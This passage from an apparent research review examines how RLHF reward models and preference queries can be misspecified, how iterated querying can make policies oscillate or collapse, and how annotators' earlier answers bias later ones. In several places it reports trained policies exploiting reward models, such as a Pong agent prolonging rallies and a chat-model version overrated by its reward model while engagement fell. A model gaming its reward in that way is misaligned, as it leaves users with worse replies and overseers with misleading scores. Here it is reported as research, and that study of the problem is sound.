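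If the two outputs in a pair can depend on each other, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit for any value of $k$. The proof divides users into three equal groups and builds a chain of outputs. Everyone gives the first output a utility of 1/3. With each new output, utility drops to zero for the group that liked the previous one most, and the other two groups each gain slightly less than half of what that group lost. With $k = 4.6$, the second output gives one group a utility of 0 and the other two 0.49. Average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.326, but 50.7% of choices favour the new output.

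Repeating this step brings average utility as close to zero as desired, while each output beats the one before. If nearly all the questions compare neighbours in the chain, the last and worst output gets the highest score. The chain is artificial, but people split almost evenly on the first few neighbouring pairs, so a rule that favours near-even questions could well select them. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with a Bradley–Terry model. It shows new and highly ranked models more often.

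### Why Nash learning keeps its guarantee

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Training then looks for a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any other permitted policy. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred output.

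Because the preference model does not have to fit all its predictions to one scale, it can record that 60% prefer A to B whether C is common or rare. In the toast example, A beats both alternatives 60% of the time, so Nash learning without a penalty always produces A. That result is stable but not obviously the best. If the 40% who dislike teasing are deeply hurt by it, B may have the higher average utility, which people's choices alone cannot show.

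Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, however the pairs are sampled, provided every pair has some chance of appearing. Their proof bounds win rates by average utilities. If $U$ is the average utility of a policy, then for any two policies

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \tfrac{k}{4}\,U(\pi) - \big(\sigma(k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,U(\pi')$$

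Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including this one, so the left side is at least zero. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{U(\pi')}{U(\pi)} \le \frac{k}{4\sigma(k) - 2}$$

which is 2.34 for $k = 4.6$. The sampling distribution appears nowhere in the argument. RLHF lacks this protection because its scores reflect how outputs did against the opponents in the data, which may be very different from the outputs the policy is allowed to produce.

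### How well people's choices fit the model

These results matter in practice only if human preferences depart more than slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two good reasons to expect some departure: people may judge different pairs by different qualities, and annotators may want different things. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that pooled preferences can form a cycle even if each person is consistent. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

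Annotators often disagree, but disagreement alone does not show misspecification. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset that Zhao and Jun also used, and add that much of it may be random error, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for. The model can even fit a population split into two equal groups with exactly opposite preferences, by giving every output the same score.

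A better test uses three outputs. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of preferring A to C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. For the toasts, that sum is 5.0, but the log odds of A over C are 0.4. The test needs many answers to the same pairs, so it can't be run on datasets in which most pairs were judged by only one person. Even with a hundred answers per pair, if all three splits are near 60 to 40, it would reliably detect only discrepancies of about 0.7 or more.

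Chen and colleagues used ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of scored replies, to build preferences over sets of four replies. For each pair of replies, they picked one quality at random, such as helpfulness, and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. After filtering the sets, they counted 118 with cycles and 4,924 that were strongly transitive. The experiment shows that cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. It doesn't show how often people choose that way, so the share of sets with cycles, about 2%, is not an estimate of how often human preferences are cyclic.

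The evidence about language models is more direct. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether models' repeated choices between pairs were strongly transitive, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. Every combination of model and dataset showed significant violations, which random noise around a single ranking could not explain. People may differ from language models, but language models supply many of the preferences used in training, including those in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, so the finding applies to that data.

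Some datasets fit the Bradley–Terry model because of how developers construct them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the preferred and rejected replies come from two independent sources, such as a strong model that always supplies the preferred reply and a weak one that always supplies the rejected reply. A reply's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak one. In this case, a good fit reflects how the two sources differ and may be little evidence of what people want.

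### What a more flexible model can fix

Modern reward models are large neural networks, which can reduce misspecification, though not always enough to make it a minor problem. A model that recognises a film's genre, for instance, can learn that someone likes short comedies but long documentaries. A large network could also learn the curve that the straight line missed and the weight on losses that expected utility theory left out.

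A larger reward model is still limited to one score per output. In the toast example, the scores could take any value, and the ranking still depended on the sample. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that several more elaborate reward models, including some that score separate qualities, still combine everything into a single number and so cannot represent cyclic preferences.

Preference models avoid this restriction but require more computation. Scoring 16 replies takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120. Another option is to model different types of annotators separately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying these types requires rankings of at least three outputs, not just choices between pairs.

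Flexible models also need data wherever they make predictions. When Munos and colleagues say that a preference model "essentially" does not depend on the sampling distribution, they are describing the limit of unlimited data. In practice, if a policy produces each of two outputs once in a thousand replies, independent sampling will pair them about twice in a million queries. The preference model must then extrapolate from similar pairs, and its prediction depends on which pairs those are.

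## What happens when each round's model supplies the next round's questions?

A reward model learns from replies written by an earlier version of the policy. As training changes the policy, it starts writing replies the reward model has never seen and drifts towards those the reward model overrates. The main argument for policy-dependent querying is that asking people about the new replies exposes these errors. The main objection is that people can then correct only the errors that appear in replies the current policy tends to write.

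### The case for fresh comparisons

Leaving out fresh comparisons caused an early failure. In some Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the beginning of training, and agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The answers came from the game's own score, so the cause was not human error but early clips that showed only part of the reward.

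*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the same problem in a small language model over four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts. A much larger reward model stood in for people, so the learned scores could be compared with "true" ones. Policies that had moved far from their starting point (a divergence above about 200) had negative true scores after one round but positive ones after four.

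Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model more data. Training the last reward model on only the newest comparisons, the same number as in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons help even without extra data. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overrating remained after the fourth.

Asking about outdated behaviour may also explain why sophisticated selection rules often barely beat random ones. In simulated control tasks, Hu, Li and colleagues found in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that rules based on disagreement often picked behaviour the current policy no longer produced. Answers about such behaviour can improve the reward model overall without helping the policy. Restricting queries to recent behaviour sped up learning. When 20% or 50% of the queries came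 from the agent's whole history instead, performance on the walking and running tasks fell.

For language models, *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports that methods using the model's own new replies clearly outperform training on a fixed dataset, but that the quality and diversity of those replies often limit these methods. The effect of using a model's own replies depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models by DPO on either stored replies or the model's own. The same preference model labelled both. The table gives length-corrected win rates against a set of reference replies.

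| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored replies, one round | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own replies, one round | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

From the start, Llama-3 gained most from training on its own replies. Zephyr did so only after a round of training on stored replies, and Phi-2 got worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples first and good ones later. That fits the table, but three models are limited evidence for a theory of stages.

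The largest deployment in this literature is at Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team kept collecting comparisons and user signals from recent conversations. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased user engagement in week-long randomised tests.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts but only 43.7% of internal prompts, and active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. So a policy can still exploit a recently trained reward model within a single round. Later versions recovered, but the team had also started keeping the reward model's win rate below 65%, so fresh data may not fully explain the recovery.

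### The loop as an equation

Chen and colleagues analyse what happens if this process continues for many rounds. Their main results concern identity preference optimisation, where the best policy has the same form as in RLHF but with an output's average win rate in place of its score:

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\, e^{w_i/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \mu_t(j)\, P_{ij}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of people who prefer output $i$ to $j$, and β is the penalty, as before. (Chen and colleagues use β for its reciprocal.) The policy from round $t$ affects the next round in two ways:

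$$\mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0, \qquad \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$$

The first equation gives the sampling distribution, in which a share λ of the outputs comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The second equation gives the reference policy, which stays fixed if α = 0 and is replaced by the latest policy every round if α = 1.

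The birthday toasts show how the sampling part can affect the result. People prefer the teasing toast A to each of the others 60% of the time, and they always prefer the warm toast B to its clumsy version C. Suppose all three start out equally common, β = 0.25 and α = 1. In the first round, the win rates are 56.7% for A, 63.3% for B and 30% for C, so B gains most. After that, the result depends on where the questions come from.

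| After round | A, B, C with queries from the latest policy | A, B, C with queries from the original mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 49%, 13% | 38%, 49%, 13% |
| 2 | 45%, 51%, 4% | 35%, 60%, 4% |
| 3 | 54%, 45%, 1% | 31%, 68%, 1% |

As C becomes rare in the questions, B loses its advantage and A overtakes it in the third round. By the tenth round, A makes up 95% of the toasts. If the original mix had been kept, B would make up over 93%.

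### Why cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate

Now suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The policy initially produces A twice as often as either B or C, and all queries come from the latest policy, with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| 4 | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| 6 | 7% | 92% | 2% |
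| 8 | 78% | 21% | 0.1% |

While A is common, C does well because most of its opponents are A, which it beats. Once C is common, B does well for the same reason, and then A does again. The policy never settles, even though every update is a correct response to the latest answers.

If the fixed source and the original reference both contain equal shares of the three outputs, an even split is an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable when

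$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

where $a$ is the majority's lead over 50%, here 0.2. Near the even split, each round rotates any small deviation and multiplies it by the square root of the left side. In the example, that is a factor of about 1.5. With α = 1, the even split is unstable however strong the penalty is. With half the queries from the fixed source and α = 0.5, the factor drops to 0.76 and small deviations die out.

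They also prove that the policy converges from any starting point, for any preferences, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\lVert P - \tfrac12 \rVert < 1$$

The norm measures how far the preferences as a whole depart from even splits. It is 0.35 for this cycle, so with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the guarantee requires α below 0.13. The guarantee is conservative, since small deviations from the even split die out for any α below 0.82. It may also be hard to use, because the norm can grow with the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for a language model.

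### Why clear preferences can make it collapse

Strongly transitive preferences rule out cycles, but the policy may then concentrate on very few outputs. If the fixed reference gives all outputs equal probability and α is below 1, a policy that has settled satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} = \frac{w_i - w_j}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

A reference that mostly follows the policy therefore weakens the penalty. At α = 0.9, this is equivalent to dividing β by ten. At α = 1, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in the long run, because each round starts where the last one ended. Chen and colleagues prove that the best output's share then approaches 100% when the preferences are strict.

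One of their examples, built from HelpSteer ratings, has four replies. The best reply beats each of its two closest rivals 73% of the time. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.25, the formula gives the best reply 29% of the probability when α = 0, 72% when α = 0.9 and 94% when α = 0.95.

Chen and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds on each of their cyclic and strongly transitive sets of preferences. On average, raising α or lowering β strengthened the oscillations in the cyclic sets and reduced the variety of outputs in the strongly transitive sets, in many cases almost to a single reply. In one cyclic example, the policy oscillated both with α = 0.9 and λ/β = 0.4 and with α = 0.45 and λ/β = 8.

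These runs kept λ at 0.5, so they tested the effects of the reference and the penalty, not the source of the queries. In additional runs that varied λ, drawing more queries from the current policy strengthened the oscillations but slightly increased the final variety under strongly transitive preferences. That increase is some evidence against the claim that policy-dependent querying itself drives collapse.

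Ties may be part of the reason. If two strong replies are equally popular head to head but one does better against weak replies, questions from a fixed source keep separating them. This stops once the questions come from a policy that no longer writes weak replies. HelpSteer's ratings are whole numbers, so such ties are probably common.

The analysis of DPO gives similar results, with stricter conditions for stability. None of these experiments involved training a language model, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real training oscillates or collapses this way.

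### Errors that stop attracting questions

The Pong agent shows how missing questions can leave a gap in the reward. Policy-dependent querying can create a similar gap later on. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that a small DPO update changes an output's log probability roughly in proportion to

$$\text{frequency in the queries} \times (\text{actual win rate} - \text{predicted win rate})$$

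However wrong the prediction is, an output that never appears gets no correction.

Suppose a good reply makes up 20% of the reference policy, and a few unlucky answers leave its score 3 points too low relative to the others. With β = 0.5, training divides its odds by $e^6$, or about 400, so its share falls to 0.06% and only about one of the next 1,000 queries will include it. With β = 1, its share would be 1.2% and about 25 queries would include it, perhaps enough to reveal the mistake. If its score were instead 3 points too high, the policy would produce it constantly and people would soon correct the error. Staircases have the same asymmetry between underestimates and overestimates.

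However, training a language model on one reply can also change how likely it is to give similar replies. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on a single comparison, a reply similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely, though no query had included it. A neglected reply can therefore become more likely again if people like a similar reply, or even less likely if they dislike the similar reply.

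In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on some initial comparisons before training the policy, to make it less likely that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy. Wolf and colleagues came closest to measuring such lasting errors, by comparing policies restarted every round with policies continued from the previous round. The continued policies overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The restarted policies, with the same way of combining the comparisons, improved every round. Interpolating between old and new policies helped on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

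So early errors can persist in a policy despite new comparisons. It is less clear whether missing questions caused this. Wolf and colleagues point to the shrinking variety of the policy's replies. This would leave less to compare, but it also makes further training harder even with a good reward model. They did not count how often the neglected replies appeared in the questions. An experiment could separate the two explanations by continuing from the same damaged policy and adding a few comparisons of those replies.

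Theory also gives a reason for optimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can rely on its current estimates without deliberately exploring uncertain outputs. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps every output's probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability, so any output the reference policy can produce remains possible. The method also draws one of the two outputs in every query from the reference policy. The total shortfall compared with the best policy then grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

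But this result requires one of the candidate models to be correct and the reference to stay fixed. The bound on the shortfall also contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If the latest policy replaces the reference every round, an output's probability can shrink by that factor each time.

### When the replies become too similar

A policy that improves also tends to become less varied. In the bread example, two independent draws are the same reply 38% of the time under the reference policy and 60% of the time under the policy with β = 0.5. Comparing a reply with itself gives no information about people's preferences. Even when the two replies differ, both may be good, so people may only slightly prefer one.

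*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected over a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As newer versions of the model supplied the replies, annotators rated a much larger share of pairs "negligibly better or unsure" and found one reply significantly better in a smaller share. Meta attributes this to the difficulty of choosing between two equally good replies.

Meta also hired more annotators and asked for more conversations with several turns, and the annotators gained experience. If long-serving annotators had become worse at telling replies apart, the ratings would have shifted in the same direction.

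*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) makes that explanation somewhat less likely. It tracked votes on Chatbot Arena between pairs of models that had not changed. When voters chose one of the two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. But they became more likely to reject both answers, with the rate rising by 1.9 percentage points a month for the same voter and the same pair of models. So people's standards can rise without their getting worse at comparing answers. These voters were visitors to a website, not Meta's trained annotators, but the result favours the view that the replies in the *Llama 2* data did become more alike.

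Comparisons between closely matched replies measure the small difference in their scores well but give little information about the scale of the scores. An answer about two replies 2 points apart carries about 42 times as much information about the scale as an answer about two replies 0.2 points apart. Later rounds may therefore rank good replies more finely while barely correcting a scale inflated in the first round. This is a calculation from the Bradley–Terry model, and none of the experiments above measured how the error in the scale changed from round to round.

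Keeping old comparisons helps because they include wider gaps between responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training in which the reward model was trained on all the preference data available, while DPO used only the latest batches. The developers also made the prompts more complex as the model improved, which gives the model new ways to fail.

In the same process, the developers also kept only pairs in which the annotator rated one reply as "better" or "significantly better", and discarded weaker preferences, which could distort the scale of the scores. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 45 clearly prefer A, 25 slightly prefer A, 20 slightly prefer B and 10 clearly prefer B. With all answers counted, A leads by 70% to 30%, a score difference of 0.85. Without the slight preferences, A leads by 82% to 18%, a difference of 1.5. Asking more people the same question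 would not remove this error, because the filter, unlike a rule that picks questions, depends on the answer itself.

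## Do earlier questions change people's later answers?

The errors described so far can arise even when each answer depends only on the current question. But people's answers also depend on earlier questions, an effect psychologists call serial dependence. When questions come in random order, this effect is unrelated to which question comes next. An adaptive system uses the last answer to pick the next question, so the effect becomes linked to the system's choice.

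The carry-over takes several forms. What people see can look more like what they just saw, or less like it. People may also tend to repeat their last response or switch to the other one, regardless of what they perceive. They may also shift their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before saying "yes". For example, a listener who becomes more cautious reports fewer faint tones even though their hearing hasn't changed.

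### Carry-over in simple judgements

In *Serial dependence predicts generalization in perceptual learning*, Pinchuk-Yacobi, Sagi and Bonneh (2026) reanalysed more than 200,000 trials from 50 people. Each trial showed a field of horizontal lines for a hundredth of a second, followed by a pattern that masked it. Three diagonal lines in the field formed a small target, and people reported whether it was vertical or horizontal. The target's orientation was random, so earlier targets did not predict the current one. Even so, the previous target biased reports towards its own orientation by 15%, and the whole run of earlier targets biased them by about 40%.

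The size of the bias depended on how well people could see the targets.

| Current target | Earlier targets | Bias from the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to see | Easy to see | 40% |
| Easy to see | Easy to see | 5% |
| Hard to see | Hard to see | 5% |

The 40% figure therefore applies when people can barely see the current target but saw the earlier ones clearly. Practice did little to reduce the bias, which stayed strong over eight days even as people learned to recognise the target with a delay of 80 milliseconds before the mask, down from 126.

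Answering a question seems to affect later answers more than just seeing it does. In *Response boosts serial dependence in the numerosity estimation task*, Morimoto and Makioka (2024) asked 33 people to estimate the number of dots in brief displays. When people answered every time, a display with many dots raised their next estimate. When they answered only every second display, the last display they had answered significantly affected their estimate, but the more recent one they had only looked at did not. Annotators answer nearly every query they see, which resembles the condition with more carry-over.

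Response habits are easiest to measure when there is no difference to perceive between the options. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015) had 30 listeners judge 500 times which of two tones was higher or louder. The tones were identical, and the computer picked the "correct" one at random. The previous response and the feedback on it explained an average of 3.3% of the variability in the next response, and significantly predicted it for 19 of the 30 listeners. People tended to repeat a response after hearing that it was correct and to switch after hearing that it was wrong. The tendency to repeat grew stronger after several identical "correct" responses in a row.

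Opposite tendencies can also hide each other. In Ho, Burr and colleagues (2019), *Auditory Perceptual History Is Propagated through Alpha Oscillations*, listeners reported which ear had received a faint tone. Their responses were biased towards the ear that had received the tone two, three or four trials earlier, but not one trial earlier. A weak habit of switching away from the previous response may have cancelled the effect of the previous tone. Testing only for an effect of the previous trial would have missed the carry-over.

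### Hard questions are the most affected

Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, looked for carry-over in 187,051 trials from 22 people. The data came from four ordinary vision and hearing experiments in which standard checks had found no problems. The researchers fitted a psychometric function that could shift from trial to trial depending on the previous seven stimuli and responses, and found significant carry-over in 19 of the 22 people.

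| | Hard trials | Easy trials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the predictable variation that came from history | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| Responses predicted correctly from history alone | 56.5% | 52.7% |

For one person, history accounted for 48% of the predictable variation on hard trials. This measure leaves out random noise, which is large. Adding history to a model that already included the stimulus raised the share of correct predictions on hard trials only from 64.8% to 65.5%.

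In preference learning, the hard questions are pairs on which people are almost evenly split, and many selection rules favour these pairs. Suppose a recent choice adds 0.4 to the log odds of preferring reply A. If people would otherwise be evenly split, the share preferring A rises to 60%. If 90% would already have preferred A, it rises only to 93%. The change in the share is roughly the shift multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is also the formula for the information in an answer, so the earlier choice changes the most answers on the questions that are most informative about a score difference. The error in the estimated difference is 0.4 for both pairs, but it is more likely to reverse the ranking when the true difference is small.

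### Why random order limits the damage

Despite the carry-over, thresholds in the data that Fründ and colleagues analysed barely changed. Allowing for history lowered them by an average of 3%. The reason is that the stimuli came in random order, so at any given level history pushed some answers towards one response and some towards the other. On a straight line, these pushes would cancel exactly. On an S-shaped curve they leave a small flattening:

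$$\text{fractional loss of slope} \approx \frac{\pi}{16}\,\sigma^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation, in log odds, of the shifts that history causes. For one person with σ = 0.52, the formula gives a loss of 5.3%, close to the measured 4% change in threshold. Halving σ would cut the loss to a quarter of that.

This may explain why few researchers address carry-over. Fründ and colleagues checked the 2011 volumes of two journals and found 54 articles in which it could have mattered, only one of which tested and corrected for it.

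### When the last answer sets the next level

A staircase loses the protection of random order because each tone depends on the previous answer. The next tone is quieter after a "yes" and louder after a "no". Someone who tends to repeat responses is therefore biased toward "yes" when the tone gets quieter and toward "no" when it gets louder. This makes them seem less sensitive to the level than they are, so the fitted curve is too flat. A tendency to switch responses makes it too steep.

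The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $x_n$ be the level on trial $n$, measured from the threshold, and let $y_n$ be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The staircase follows

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - s\,y_n$$

where $s$ is the step. In the long run, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the variance of $y$ is 1. The variance of the level also stops changing, which requires

$$-2s\,\text{Cov}(x_n, y_n) + s^2 = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \text{Cov}(x_n, y_n) = \frac{s}{2}$$

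The next level is the current one minus $s$ times the answer, so its covariance with that answer is $s/2 - s = -s/2$. This negative link exists for any listener. It distorts the slope only if the listener's answers also depend on the previous answer:

$$y_n = b\,x_n + h\,y_{n-1} + \text{noise}$$

The true slope is $b$, and $h$ is the strength of the habit, positive for repeating and negative for switching. Let $V$ be the variance of the level. Taking the covariance of both sides with $x_n$ gives

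$$\frac{s}{2} = bV - \frac{hs}{2}$$

A researcher who ignores the habit fits a slope of $\text{Cov}(x_n, y_n)/V$. Solving for $V$ and substituting gives

$$\text{fitted slope} = \frac{b}{1+h}$$

| Habit $h$ | Chance of repeating the last answer at threshold | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 40% | 25% too steep |
| −0.1 | 45% | 11% too steep |
| 0 | 50% | correct |
| 0.1 | 55% | 9% too flat |
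| 0.2 | 60% | 17% too flat |

If the levels come in random order, the current level is uncorrelated with the previous answer, so the term with $h$ disappears and the fitted slope is $b$.

Counting how the staircase reaches a level gives the same result. Take a level one step below the threshold, where the listener would say "yes" 40% of the time without the habit. With $h = 0.2$, the chance is 50% just after a "yes" and 30% just after a "no". The staircase arrives from above after a "yes" and from below after a "no". In the long run it crosses between two neighbouring levels equally often in each direction, so each "yes" that takes it below this level has a matching "no" that brings it back. If $p$ is the overall share of "yes" answers at this level, a share $p$ of arrivals must therefore come from below:

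$$p = 0.5(1-p) + 0.3p$$

This gives $p = 0.417$. The distance from 50% has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 8.3, the 17% reduction shown in the table. The same count works at every level, so the result does not require the psychometric function to be a straight line.

This error does not shrink as answers accumulate, unlike the slope bias of a stable listener. In a short test, the two errors could partly cancel for someone who repeats answers, but they would add up for someone who switches.

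Habits of this size are realistic. When the stimulus gives no clue, a habit of strength $h$ explains a fraction $h^2$ of the variability in responses. Jones and colleagues measured 3.3%, which corresponds to an $h$ of about 0.18 in either direction. With a habit that strong, a staircase would give a slope about 15% too flat or 22% too steep. These figures are rough because the listeners in their study got random feedback, and the 3.3% includes its effect.

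The calculation applies when the response itself moves the level, but not when a listener picks one of two intervals and the tone gets quieter after correct picks. In that test, the computer decides at random which interval contains the target, so a habit of picking the first interval is as likely to be right as wrong. The habit acts like extra noise and worsens the measured threshold. Jones and colleagues found that such habits weakened with practice in tests of this kind, which accounted for about 13% of listeners' apparent improvement in telling pitches apart.

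A preference query can have the same structure as the yes–no test. A system might use such queries to measure how much detail a user would give up for a shorter answer. If the user picks the shorter reply, the next pair includes an even shorter one with less detail. If the user picks the longer reply, the short reply in the next pair leaves out less. A user who tends to repeat their last choice would then appear to care less about lost detail than they do. Randomly swapping the replies between left and right would not help, because the user's habit is to favor brevity, not one side of the screen.

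### Cautious and changing observers

People may change over the course of a session. Doll, Veltink and Buitenweg (2015), in *Observation of time-dependent psychophysical functions and accounting for threshold drifts*, simulated people whose threshold for feeling an electrical pulse rose during a ten-minute adaptive test. With about 240 pulses per test, an analysis that assumed a constant threshold gave roughly the average threshold over the session. But its curve relating pulse strength to the chance of feeling the pulse was too flat, because it averaged steeper curves that shifted as the threshold rose.

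They also reanalysed data from two real people whose thresholds drifted. Letting the threshold vary over time made the estimated slope nearly ten times as steep for one person and about two and a half times as steep for the other. The true slopes are unknown, and each time-varying estimate used only 25 answers, so slope bias may have made some of them too steep. In the simulations, however, the same method's estimates stayed close to the true slope.

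Carry-over has to be fairly strong to flatten a curve this way. *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* reports simulations based on a ferret's responses, in which the curve became noticeably shallower only when the carry-over was large compared with the animal's internal noise. The average threshold was almost the same with carry-over (46.3 decibels) as without it (46.6 decibels).

Estimates also look more certain than they are when people's behavior changes during testing. *Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior* (Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann, 2011) found in simulations that confidence intervals were too narrow, and that collecting more trials did not fix this. The intervals are calculated as if answers were independent, but answers given in the same mood or state of fatigue partly repeat the same information. A selection rule that relies on such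 intervals could stop asking about a pair too soon.

A constant criterion can distort a threshold as well. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) had 69 people look for grey circles on a checkerboard. A staircase searched for the contrast at which people would report the circles about 70% of the time. In a later test at that contrast, half the displays had no circles, and people were right 84% of the time. The researchers attribute the gap to caution, because people who are reluctant to say "yes" need more contrast before they report a circle. But the 70% covers only displays with circles, while the 84% also includes empty displays. Someone who reports 70% of the circles and wrongly reports circles in 10% of the empty displays would be right 80% of the time.

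Adaptive order did not cause this error, since constant stimuli led to 85%. A staircase that included empty displays and adjusted the contrast based on overall accuracy led to 71%. Such corrections are rare in adaptive testing, according to *A new adaptive procedure for estimating perceptual thresholds* (Fioravanti, Braun and colleagues, 2021).

An adaptive test might even cause the changes in behavior that its model leaves out. Jones and colleagues point out that a listener in a staircase can anticipate the next level and adjust their criterion to it. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* raises the possibility that people adapt to the mix of stimuli an adaptive method shows them. If people behave the same way throughout, the order of the questions is harmless, but the paper treats that consistency as an assumption that still needs testing.

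### From tones to judgements of quality

Quality has no physical scale, so people have to build one as they go, partly from the examples they have seen. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) asked online workers to rate circles one at a time by their size relative to the whole set. The workers did not know what was coming. In one experiment, 240 workers each rated five circles, and two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders. The smallest circle got higher ratings when it came early, and the largest when it came late. Workers apparently avoided extreme ratings until they had seen more of the set.

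In another experiment, 50 workers rated ten circles on a ten-point scale. The last five circles were large and were the same for everyone. Their ratings averaged 8.99 when the first five circles were small, and 6.78 when the first five were the same large circles. The workers were right to change their ratings, because the instructions asked for a comparison with the whole set, which made the correct averages 8 and about 5.5. The same adjustment would be an error if workers were asked to rate how helpful a reply is in absolute terms.

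A third experiment did reveal mistakes. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first, then three large ones, then the second smallest. At the end, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given it a lower rating. Seeing the three large circles had changed how they used the rating scale.

Preference queries partly avoid the effect of shifting standards because people judge both replies at the same moment. If a run of poor replies makes an annotator half a point more generous, both replies gain half a point and the better one still scores higher. Shifting standards have more effect when annotators also rate how much better a reply is, or can reject both. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, showed their rising standards by rejecting both replies. Filters that keep only strong preferences, like the one used for Llama 3, would pass these shifts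 on to the reward model.

A shift in what people care about would not cancel out either. After ten rambling replies, an annotator may be so tired of length that they prefer a curt answer to a complete one. Comparing circles can't test this, because the circles differ only in size.

Order may also matter within a pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected judgements from three to five annotators on each of several thousand pairs of replies. The second reply won in 41.6% of the pairs and the first in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest. Annotators may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies. The helpfulness ratings show a similar gap, but they don't settle the question because annotators saw both replies while rating each one. Showing the same pairs in reverse order would help separate the two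 explanations.

If reading order caused the whole gap, its effect would equal a score bonus of about 0.13 for the second reply. That is small, and randomising the order stops it from favouring either reply. But this bias occurs within a single query, so it is little evidence about whether one query affects the next.

A direct test could copy the circle experiment. Two random groups would judge the same pair of replies, one after a series of long-winded replies and the other after a series of terse ones. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% in the share of people who prefer one of the replies, with reasonable confidence, would take about 1,600 answers in each group, which is small by the standards of RLHF datasets. None of the experiments above did this with written replies, so the size of the effect in preference data can only be inferred.

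### Preferences that form during annotation

Carry-over could be larger for judgements about values, where people may not have settled opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF treats annotators' answers as measurements of existing preferences, though some of them are not. Their argument draws on decades of survey and decision research. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later work showed that people often construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

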